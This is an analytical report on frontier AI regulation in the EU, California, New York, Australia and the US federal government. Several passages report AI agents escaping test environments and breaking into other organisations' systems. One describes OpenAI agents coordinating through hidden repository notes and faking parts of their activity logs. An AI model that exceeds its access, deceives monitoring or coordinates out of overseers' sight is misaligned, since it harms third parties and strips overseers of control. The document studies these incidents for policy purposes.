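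| | OpenAI | xAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic risk | Can rely on the Code | Can rely on the Code | Must show other adequate means |
| Transparency and copyright | Can rely on the Code | Must show other adequate means | Must show other adequate means |
| Legal duties and maximum fines | Same | Same | Same |

If all three release a model above the computation threshold, OpenAI and xAI can work through the ten commitments and keep a record for each. Meta can use its own safety framework, but it will be less certain that it complies, because it has to persuade the Commission that the framework covers everything in Article 55 without an agreed list to measure it against. xAI is in the same position as Meta on copyright. It said in 2025 that it supported AI safety but considered the copyright provisions an overreach.

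A harmonised standard would protect companies more than the Code does. Companies that followed the standard would be presumed to meet the duties it covers, and the Commission would need evidence to overturn that presumption. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, confirms that codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity".

The same law removed the Commission's power to approve a code formally and give it "general validity" throughout the EU. The Commission now only assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes the result. But *Article 56* still lets the Commission write common rules if the AI Office finds a code inadequate. Companies that weaken the Code too much could therefore face binding rules that they had less say in.

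### The missing standards

Under the Act, the Code is a stopgap until a harmonised standard is ready, but none appears to exist for general-purpose models. A European edition of ISO/IEC 42001 is not enough, because a harmonised standard needs a request from the Commission and a reference in the EU's Official Journal as well as publication by a European standards body.

European standards bodies have also been late with the standards for high-risk AI systems, such as those companies use to screen job applicants. The European Parliament and Council gave this delay as one reason complying with the Act had been harder than expected. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that the two institutions postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to December 2027 and for those inside regulated products to August 2028.

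The amendments did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. The Code is probably part of the reason. A group of experts wrote it in less than a year, whereas a formal standard needs consensus among national bodies and usually takes several years. If frontier developers had needed a harmonised standard to know how to comply, they would have had the same argument for delay as the makers of high-risk systems.

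### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not enforce the rules for general-purpose models during their first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order companies to fix problems and impose fines. Models on the market before August 2025 have until 2027 to comply, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

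The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit therefore applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million. The Act's better-known maximum of 7% applies only to banned uses of AI.

A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, or 3% of its turnover. If it would gain €100 million by skipping its safety tests, even the maximum fine would deter it only if the Commission caught and punished more than one violation in three. That will be difficult with few inspectors, and the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Commission can also restrict access to the European market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*), which could cost a large developer far more than the maximum fine.

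The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed the requests to Euractiv, which reported that they covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). More than 30 companies received one, according to the Spanish website TIC's en la Web (*Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act*, 2026). There are far fewer frontier developers than that, so many of the letters must have gone to companies with less advanced models.

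The requests followed a summer in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. In one case, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said it was "high time" for developers to get their models under control, and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict or recall a model (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October Virkkunen said the AI Office had asked about security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

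According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarised a Euronews report, those questions concerned the Hugging Face attack and a separate case in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. The AI Office had found that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient. It is unclear whether the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic new requests or Virkkunen was describing the ones from August. No fine or recall appears to have followed by early December.

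Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act mainly regulates models that companies put on the EU market, and the OpenAI model had not been released. However, Article 55 explicitly mentions risks from a model's development. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the Code, under which they assess risks throughout development, but a voluntary signature cannot widen the Commission's legal powers.

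The incidents also raised doubts about reporting. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post. But Euractiv reported that OpenAI had notified the EU under the Act. Both could be true if the blog post came before the notification, which the Code's five-day deadline allows.

### Is the Code too heavy or too weak?

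Meta's complaint that the Code goes beyond the Act has some merit. The chapter includes risk committees and staff surveys, for example, which Article 55 does not mention. But the Act requires companies to assess and reduce risk without specifying how, so almost any detailed method would include something that is not in the law. The surveys are also only an example of good practice, and companies can assign responsibility for risk other than through a committee.

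A better argument is that the chapter makes costs hard to predict. It often requires signatories to use "state of the art" methods, which the glossary defines as going beyond best practice. When one company develops a better test, the others may have to adopt it or find something equally good. This helps safety in a fast-moving field but undermines the legal certainty signatories are supposed to get. Small companies are partly protected because they can write shorter reports and ask the AI Office for help, and most have no model near the threshold.

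Companies have no legal obligation to sign the Code, which is the usual reply to Meta. But if officials who know the Code well judge every company against it, a company with a different but equally safe approach would have to explain every departure. Publishing an example of "alternative adequate means" that the Commission has accepted would show that companies can, in practice, comply without following the Code.

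Critics who think the code is too weak can point to the missing performance indicators, the lost commitment on whistleblowers and companies' freedom to set their own limits. The lack of indicators is the easiest of these to defend. The government institutes got different scores when they ran the same model on a school maths test, so a numerical target for catastrophic risk in 2025 might have been precise but not meaningful. Weaker protection for whistleblowers is harder to justify, because companies could have promised not to punish them without waiting for better science. An existing EU law protects people who report breaches, but a separate commitment would have covered dangers that are not clearly illegal.

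The Code's public disclosure requirements are also weak. Companies must publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove sensitive details. The AI Office therefore sees much more than rivals or researchers do. Mistral, which had no published framework in METR's list, could satisfy the Code with a framework that it never publishes in full. This would still be an improvement on the commitment Mistral made in Seoul, which nobody had the power to enforce.

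The Code's most serious weakness is that companies set their own limits. The Commission can order changes if it decides that a company's criteria do not meet Article 55. Whether the Code is weak in practice depends largely on whether the Commission is willing to order changes even when a company has followed every procedural step. It has not yet publicly done so.

### Whether companies apply it outside Europe

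The Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Some of the Code's requirements are hard to confine to Europe. Developers usually train one model for the whole world, so protecting its weights from theft requires securing every copy, including those outside Europe. In July 2025 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models, and thought it might indicate the norms that will shape expectations globally.

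There is some evidence that European rules influence American companies' paperwork, since OpenAI uses one governance framework for both the Code and California's law. But this does not show that OpenAI tests its models more thoroughly because of those rules. Similarities between the Code and American practice are also weak evidence of European influence, because the drafters took much of the Code's safety and security chapter from American companies.

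Anthropic's behaviour suggests that the Code's influence has limits. The company signed the Code in 2025, but in February 2026 it weakened its own worldwide policy by dropping an implied promise to pause. The Code may still require Anthropic to stop if it cannot keep risks acceptable, at least for models it offers in Europe.

Companies can also keep a model out of Europe, release it there later or offer a different version there. Such regional differences are more practical for safeguards around a model, such as filters and monitoring, than for the testing of the model itself. According to Cornelißen, the Commission would not comment on which versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were available in the EU. This makes it hard for outsiders to check whether Europeans get the same product as users elsewhere.

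Chinese developers have shown the least interest in the code. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu are not on the Commission's list of signatories, although each would have to show compliance another way if it offered a model with systemic risk in the EU. If such a model were free to download, the Commission could fine the developer or restrict the model's distribution in Europe, but recalling it would achieve little.

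## Laws built on company safety frameworks: California and after

California lets companies write their own frameworks for making frontier models safe, but makes it illegal for the largest companies to ignore the frameworks they write. The European Union instead wrote its own guidance, which companies may follow to show that they comply with its law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* describes it as an attempt to turn voluntary corporate commitments into enforceable accountability. According to the findings in the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice, but not all of them reported enough to protect the public.

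SB 53 was a compromise after Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. SB 1047 would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut a model down, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. SB 53 left out both requirements. Even so, Anthropic was the only major AI company to support it publicly, according to Axios' *Newsom signs major California AI bill* (2025). This is slightly surprising, because several of the others had promised in Seoul to publish frameworks much like the ones the bill required. A company that intends to keep such a promise should lose little if the law requires it to, unless it worries about arguing over the details in court.

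### What SB 53 requires

The law covers general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. That is ten times the EU's threshold and the same as the one in Biden's rescinded executive order (DLA Piper, 2025). The ten thousand chips that would reach the EU's threshold in 29 days would need about 290 days to reach California's. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total, so a developer can't stay below it by moving work to the later stages of training.

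Any company that trains such a model must publish basic facts about it and report serious incidents. The heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers, meaning companies that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. This spares small firms, but revenue is an odd measure of who could cause a catastrophe. A start-up that has raised billions from investors but has no revenue yet could train a frontier model without having to write a safety framework.

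The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

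| Duty | Who has it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and comply with it | Large developers | Review it yearly; publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days |
| Publish a transparency report on each new model | All frontier developers; large ones add their risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators | By the release date |
| Send the state a summary of risks from using models internally | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company chooses |
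| Report a critical safety incident | All frontier developers | 15 days after discovering it, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

The framework must describe how the company approaches ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside evaluation, the security of unreleased model weights, and the danger that a model used internally will get around the company's oversight. Most of these were already common in the frameworks that METR compared in 2025. Internal use is the most valuable addition, since the White House pledges required red-teaming only for major public releases.

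The framework must also describe how the company incorporates "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The law doesn't name any standards or require a company to adopt one. A developer could cite ISO/IEC 42001 and a few Frontier Model Forum reports, or explain why it finds the existing standards unsuitable. But if it writes that it follows a standard and then doesn't, it may break the law. Voluntary guidance from ISO or an industry body can therefore become enforceable in California against companies that say they follow it. International standards could also affect the law more slowly, through changes to its definitions. By January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the main definitions, taking account of widely accepted international standards.

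The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not stop them from telling, or punish them for telling, the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk or about a violation of the law. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway.

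This protection is strong but covers a fairly small group. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised late amendments for narrowing who qualifies. An engineer who works on training and happens to learn that a colleague skipped a safety test may not qualify. California's general whistleblower law would still protect that engineer for reporting a violation, but probably not for reporting a danger that breaks no law.

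The penalty depends on the violation's severity, up to a maximum of $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. A developer with a yearly revenue of $10 billion takes in $1 million in less than an hour. The EU could fine the same company 300 times as much. In the two-company game, *F* is so small that even certain detection would not deter a company that expected to gain $10 million by releasing a model a few weeks early. If the law changes such a company's behaviour, it will mostly be because the company fears embarrassment, or fears that a proven violation will help people who sue over something else.

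### A skipped test in 2024 and in 2026

Suppose a large developer promises in its framework that, before every release, outside biologists will measure how much the new model helps a novice plan an attack. Then a rival releases a strong model. The biologists need three more weeks, and the developer decides to release its own model without waiting for them.

Anthropic admitted in 2024 that it had finished some tests late and left out some techniques. These lapses broke the company's promise but had no reported legal consequences. A consumer protection agency might have argued that a company in this position had deceived its customers, but it would have needed to show that the promise was likely to mislead them about something that mattered.

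In 2026, a developer that skips a test promised in its own framework may have violated SB 53, even if the model is not dangerous and nobody relied on the promise. The developer's transparency report must also summarise its risk assessments and the role of outsiders in them, so an honest report would reveal that the test was not done. Falsely claiming to have done it would be a separate violation and would raise the maximum penalty from $1 million to $2 million.

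A developer might try to avoid being held to a commitment by deleting it from its framework first. SB 53 lets companies change their frameworks and gives them 30 days to publish a material change with a justification. It doesn't specify what happens if a company drops a test on Monday, releases the model on Tuesday and publishes the new framework four weeks later. A court could reasonably hold the company to the version that was public on Tuesday.

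A real dispute resembles this example. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported on a complaint by the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog. OpenAI said in a framework published in May that it would assess each new model for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for harmful manipulation and for loss of control, and give it a risk tier from one to three in each category. It then released GPT-5.6, an earlier preview of it, and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied. It pointed to its older Preparedness Framework, under which it had tested the models, and said the newer document explains how those practices fit regulatory requirements.

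That reply works better for cyberattacks than for loss of control, which the Midas Project says the older framework does not assess. SB 53 also names loss of control as a danger, but not harmful manipulation, so the missing loss-of-control tier is the strongest part of the complaint. If OpenAI never assigned the tiers, even internally, it may not have followed its framework. If it assigned them but did not publish them, its transparency reports may not have included the results that the law requires. The Attorney General does not appear to have announced a decision on the complaint.

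### The modest framework

OpenAI could have avoided this complaint by promising less. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill set no particular standards and only required developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Forlini that it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are".

The law even gives companies a reason to promise less. Suppose a company has a 98% chance of completing each test it has promised, and the tests are independent. If it promises 20 tests for a new model, it has about a 33% chance of missing at least one. If it promises five, the chance is about 10%. A company that promises 20 tests is therefore more than three times as likely to break the law, although it will almost certainly run far more tests. The low penalty limits this effect, because $1 million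 is a weak reason to abandon a good framework. Raising the penalty without also setting a minimum for what companies must promise would make them more likely to keep their promises, but it would also discourage them from making demanding ones.

Supporters reply that publication lets outsiders compare developers. When every large developer has to cover the same ten topics, customers, journalists and rivals can spot a thin answer and ask about it. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* defends the design because it leaves room for experiments. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The Midas Project's complaint supports them to some extent, because the group could not have made it without OpenAI's published framework.

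Outsiders were already comparing frameworks before the law. Stelling and colleagues gave the best of twelve frameworks only 35% in 2025, and Anthropic weakened its policy a few months later despite public scrutiny. Companies' disclosure does not seem to be improving steadily either. Rishi Bommasani, whose Stanford University group scores AI companies on transparency, told CalMatters (2025) that the average score had fallen over the past year and that only three of the 13 companies studied regularly reported incidents. A legal duty should stop companies from publishing nothing, but it is less likely to produce a demanding framework unless somebody with power over the company, such as a large customer or an insurer, reads it and cares about its content.

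Comparing documents also can't show whether a company follows them. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) pointed out that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

### The first year

In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment published *Trust but Verify*, by Ziosi and twelve co-authors (2026), a long guide to carrying out SB 53. It explains that the law lets companies design their own risk management, because they have most of the expertise, and relies on public bodies to verify what they say. This is meant to produce evidence that later laws can use. One author has since joined Anthropic and another the state office that receives incident reports, so their sympathy for the approach is unsurprising. It is more telling that they think California still needs better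 evaluators, enough information about serious incidents, and a response to AI that automates AI research, because the first two make up most of verification.

Many practical choices also remain open, according to Ziosi, including how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort through incident information. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at an August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law, Mission Local reported. The public cannot request the incident reports, so outsiders will struggle to use them to check compliance. The Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymised, combined information once a year from 2027.

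The incident rules did not cover the summer's best-known incident, the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. A state official told the August hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold". Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, meaning death, injury or damage on a catastrophic scale. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This category might have applied, because Mission Local reported that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. The law excludes deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", but OpenAI was testing hacking, so it is debatable whether the exclusion would cover faked logs.

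OpenAI asked California to close part of the gap. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, it proposed in August requiring developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for potential serious incidents. It defined these narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise confidential information, so an agent that damaged a system without reaching anything confidential might not count. Still, OpenAI had opposed SB 53 and was now asking for a duty that would apply to itself, as one would expect from a company that wants a binding rule for everyone.

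California then added part of a system for verification. On 9 September Newsom signed two laws on auditing, as Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reported. SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors by 2029. OpenAI supported both. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because they would give California its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing. Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations, as Kuang's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported.

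The state's main case against a frontier developer relies on older law. Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI over the incidents in September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), and sued in November. The title page of the department's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53, although unfair competition law lets the state base claims on violations of other statutes. Bonta alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies while assuring the public that its testing was under control, and that it answered his subpoenas with little more than public information. Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026)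 reports that OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit appears to single the company out for a challenge that every major lab has identified.

Bonta wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, which could cost the company far more than SB 53's penalties. If he wins, it will mean that breaking a safety promise in 2024 was riskier than most companies assumed. His complaint about the subpoenas, if accurate, shows how hard verification is without a right to inspect. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but according to the complaint it refused to give details of all the incidents it knew of.

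### New York's version

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was tougher than SB 53. It would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The Carnegie Endowment noted at the time that the bill, like SB 53, also required developers to publish safety protocols.

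Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and the amended law follows California's closely. The amendments removed the ban on deploying models that pose an unreasonable risk. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York kept its requirement that developers report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and is setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

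Because the laws are similar, companies can write one framework for both states, but New York's law also repeats California's mistakes. According to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, both laws generally require actual harm before an incident counts as critical. A repeat of the Hugging Face attack would therefore probably not be reportable in New York either, so the state's 72-hour reporting deadline would not apply.

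Illinois has enacted a law similar to California's and New York's. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on regulating frontier AI through published safety frameworks. This consensus may have emerged because the governors of California and New York signed the parts of their states' legislation that resembled what leading companies already did and rejected the parts that went much further.

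### Australia's six duties

Australia has announced a plan that would go further, but it has not yet introduced a bill. On 10 November 2026 the government proposed six duties for frontier AI companies that want to operate in the country, as reported in EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026). Companies would have to:

- maintain security controls during development and deployment
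- take responsibility for managing serious risks from their models
- allow independent evaluations
- report incidents quickly
- publish safety and security frameworks
- comply with updated standards as the technology changes

Four of these resemble duties in SB 53 or topics in its frameworks. The duty to allow independent evaluations is new, because California only requires companies to describe how they use outside evaluators. The last duty could matter most, because if Australia updated its standards as testing improved, a company could no longer satisfy the law by keeping a weak promise. But the government hasn't said who would write the standards, and a regulator in a fairly small market might adopt someone else's.

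It has also not announced the size of the penalties, a date for the bill or whether the planned regulator could block a release. The same day, it accepted 18 recommendations from a review of an OpenAI model's unauthorised access to a government health statistics portal. The recommendations are separate from the six duties and include considering both mandatory deadlines for reporting AI safety incidents and a criminal offence of failing to prevent one.

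### Whether state laws should survive

A US federal law can override state laws on the same subject (pre-emption). In 2025 a Senate committee tried to impose a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation by making it a condition of broadband funding, according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*. The full Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

The next attempt to pre-empt state laws offered federal rules in exchange. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft called the Great American AI Act. ArcaMax reported that it would have required developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks, much as California does. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the draft's pre-emption language could apply to all three state frontier laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress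 Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought that as written it would do more harm than good because it would override so much state law.

In July Obernolte and Trahan turned part of the draft into a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, with two more sponsors from each party (Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). According to an analysis by FAI, a think tank, the bill would have overridden new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure for frontier models, but mostly left states free to regulate how people use AI.

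The best argument for pre-emption is that models cross state lines and complying with fifty sets of rules would be expensive. If the laws differ only in strictness, complying with all of them costs little more than complying with the strictest. For example, a company that reports every incident within 72 hours meets both New York's deadline and California's, except in emergencies, which California requires companies to report within 24 hours. Compliance costs much more when laws use different definitions, forms and auditors. So far the state laws are mostly alike, which weakens the case for overriding them now, though California's new auditing regime may change that.

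Opponents want Congress to set minimum standards. In September a coalition that included ARI (2026), Consumer Reports and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund asked the Senate for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. California's cities don't have that freedom under SB 53, which overrides local rules on catastrophic risk from frontier developers. To avoid duplication, the state's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal incident-reporting rule that is substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter, and a developer can then comply with the federal rule instead.

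It can be hard to tell which of two laws is stricter. FPF found that the June federal draft, unlike the state laws, did not require actual harm before an incident counted as critical, but that it left out models that deceive their developers. The draft was therefore stricter than California's law in the first respect and weaker in the second. Companies would have both laws' duties if the federal law set a floor, but only the federal duties if it pre-empted state law.

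### Two federal bills and a draft

By December the politics had shifted. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compared three proposals: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte no longer formally sponsored; Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act; and the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft. Under each, a Commerce Department regulator would run a system of evaluations, and the government could block dangerous models. None of the three would override stronger state laws.

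| | Status in December 2026 | Who tests | Who may block a release | What happens to state law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force | The developer, with outsiders if it chooses | Nobody | Yields if federal law overrides it |
| RAISE Act, amended | Enacted, in force from January 2027 | The developer | Nobody | Yields if federal law overrides it |
| Australia's plan | Announced, no bill | Independent evaluators, not yet named | Not announced | Does not arise |
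| FRONTIER Act, revised | Bill | Independent verification organisations | The federal government | Stronger state laws survive |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Independent verification organisations | The federal regulator, whose approval every release of an advanced model would need | Stronger state laws survive |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary | Stronger state laws survive |

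The FRONTIER Act is the closest to California's approach because it sets no binding federal safety standards. Under the MONITOR Act, a developer could not release an advanced model until the regulator approved it. If the regulator only has the power to block releases, a model comes out unless an official acts in time. An understaffed regulator would therefore delay releases under the MONITOR Act and let them through under the other two.

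Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three proposals. Models would have to meet government standards, so a company could not weaken the requirements by rewriting its framework. Evaluators would test models before both internal use and release, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models improve and require a minimum level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. This would be a lot of work for an office that had no permanent leader in November. The other two proposals would use private verifiers, who can probably be hired faster but, like SAFA's auditors, may depend on the companies they examine.

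Neither the bills nor the draft is close to becoming law. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then must start again in the next one, which Democrats will control. Only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor, and any bill that passes would need President Trump's signature or enough votes in Congress to override his veto. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures, apart from an emergency power to halt models, would take effect 18 months after it became law. If it became law in July 2027, they would start in January 2029. In the meantime, developers would release several generations of models, and most of their binding safety duties in the United States would still come from state laws, which the earlier federal proposals would have overridden.

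## The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

While members of Congress drafted those bills, the Trump administration dealt with frontier developers through three voluntary arrangements: an executive order on 2 June 2026, a framework for reviewing models in August, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for all AI. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that, on the day of the accord, Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

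The order and the framework mainly concerned what an attacker could do with a powerful model. Over the summer, models being tested at several companies got into other organisations' systems, and the accord is mostly about whether companies can control their own models.

### The June order

The order replaced a draft that Trump had postponed in May. The draft gave the government 90 days to review a model that a company volunteered, and the final version cut this to 30, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* cited a Politico report of three camps inside the administration. David Sacks favoured innovation, while Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted tighter restrictions because foreign adversaries might turn models such as Claude Mythos into weapons. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and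 Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, wanted companies to give the government a voluntary first look, which is largely what the order provides.

Agencies led by the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, had 60 days to devise classified tests of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. They also had to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that the NSA's director, not a civilian body such as NIST, makes the final decision about each model.

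A developer may ask whether its model is covered. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause ruling out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" under this part of the order.

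Secret tests are harder to train for, but a developer in the United States can learn only from the NSA whether its model is covered. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts this classified process with the European Union's public criteria, which let a developer work out for itself whether its training passed the threshold of 10²⁵ operations.

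The order was also narrow, since a model that was excellent at biology but mediocre at hacking would not qualify. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) concluded that the policy centred on cybersecurity and national security, not on broader AI safety, even as the leading companies were warning about their own models. The review was voluntary, but in the same month the government froze Anthropic's strongest models with an export-control order, and a company that had seen this happen to a rival might not feel free to decline.

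### The unpublished review framework

On 4 August, officials presented the finished framework at the White House to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, which agreed to it. The administration did not plan to publish it. Most of what outsiders know comes from people familiar with the process and from press reports. Nolan (2026) brought these accounts together in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*.

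By these accounts, the framework covers closed models, whose weights the developer does not release, if they are state of the art and pose a national security risk. A person familiar with the briefing said that officials had not clearly defined either condition. Under the framework, companies should submit a model when it is nearly ready to launch. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and the company's own employees have limited use of it.

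The limit on employees is the most interesting of these terms, because companies can use a powerful model internally long before the public sees it. But it also makes volunteering less attractive, since a company that submits its best model may lose most of a month's work with it and fall behind rivals that submit nothing.

Smaller and open-source developers complain that they were left out of the discussions. They also complain that the framework appears to omit open models, which may lead customers to prefer closed models that look "government-approved". Nolan reports that others think the omission could help developers who are catching up, because they would face fewer obstacles. Both effects are plausible. The first would mostly affect sales to banks, hospitals and government agencies, which tend to want official reassurance, while the second would mostly affect how quickly a developer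 can release a model. Neither Nolan's article nor the main public letter on the subject names a small developer who has complained, so it is hard to tell how many share these concerns.

That letter came from ARI (2026) and 27 other advocacy groups, including Americans for Prosperity on the right and Public Citizen on the left. They accepted that the government might have to keep parts of the framework confidential, but wanted it to disclose the standards, the requirements and the review process. They also warned that a framework shared only with the largest companies could enable regulatory capture.

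Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that usually opposes heavy regulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan wanted the work moved to a civilian agency. The government could answer much of this criticism by publishing the rules on which models are covered and how a company becomes a trusted partner, which would not reveal its tests or help anyone cheat on them.

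### Models that left their tests

OpenAI had the most serious incident. It began in early May, according to Nolan's summary of an account two OpenAI researchers gave at a security conference in August. Agents struggling with their tasks in an evaluation of an unreleased model started leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. The notes gradually became a kind of message board that agents used to divide up the work. In July, hundreds of agents left the testing area and attacked Hugging Face, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). The attack came about two months after the first notes, which was plenty of time for a monitoring system to detect agents coordinating in ways nobody had asked for.

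Nextgov reported that OpenAI's agents had also accessed data from the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission and had tried to hack the Education Department's website.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which Claude models got onto the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. In August, Meta became the third company to disclose such an incident. Its Muse Spark 1.1 model gained unintended internet access, broke into an unnamed company's systems and made unauthorised changes. Irregular, the outside firm that had set up the test environment incorrectly, said that the model had not escaped and that Anthropic had disclosed the same kind of mistake a week earlier.

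Faulty setups and escapes require different precautions. A company can catch many setup errors by checking a test network before it switches the model on, but it has to watch agents while they work to catch those that find their own way out. The distinction is less reassuring than Irregular's statement might suggest, because Meta's model still attacked a stranger once it had the chance. The case also shows that outside testers can create risks as well as find them.

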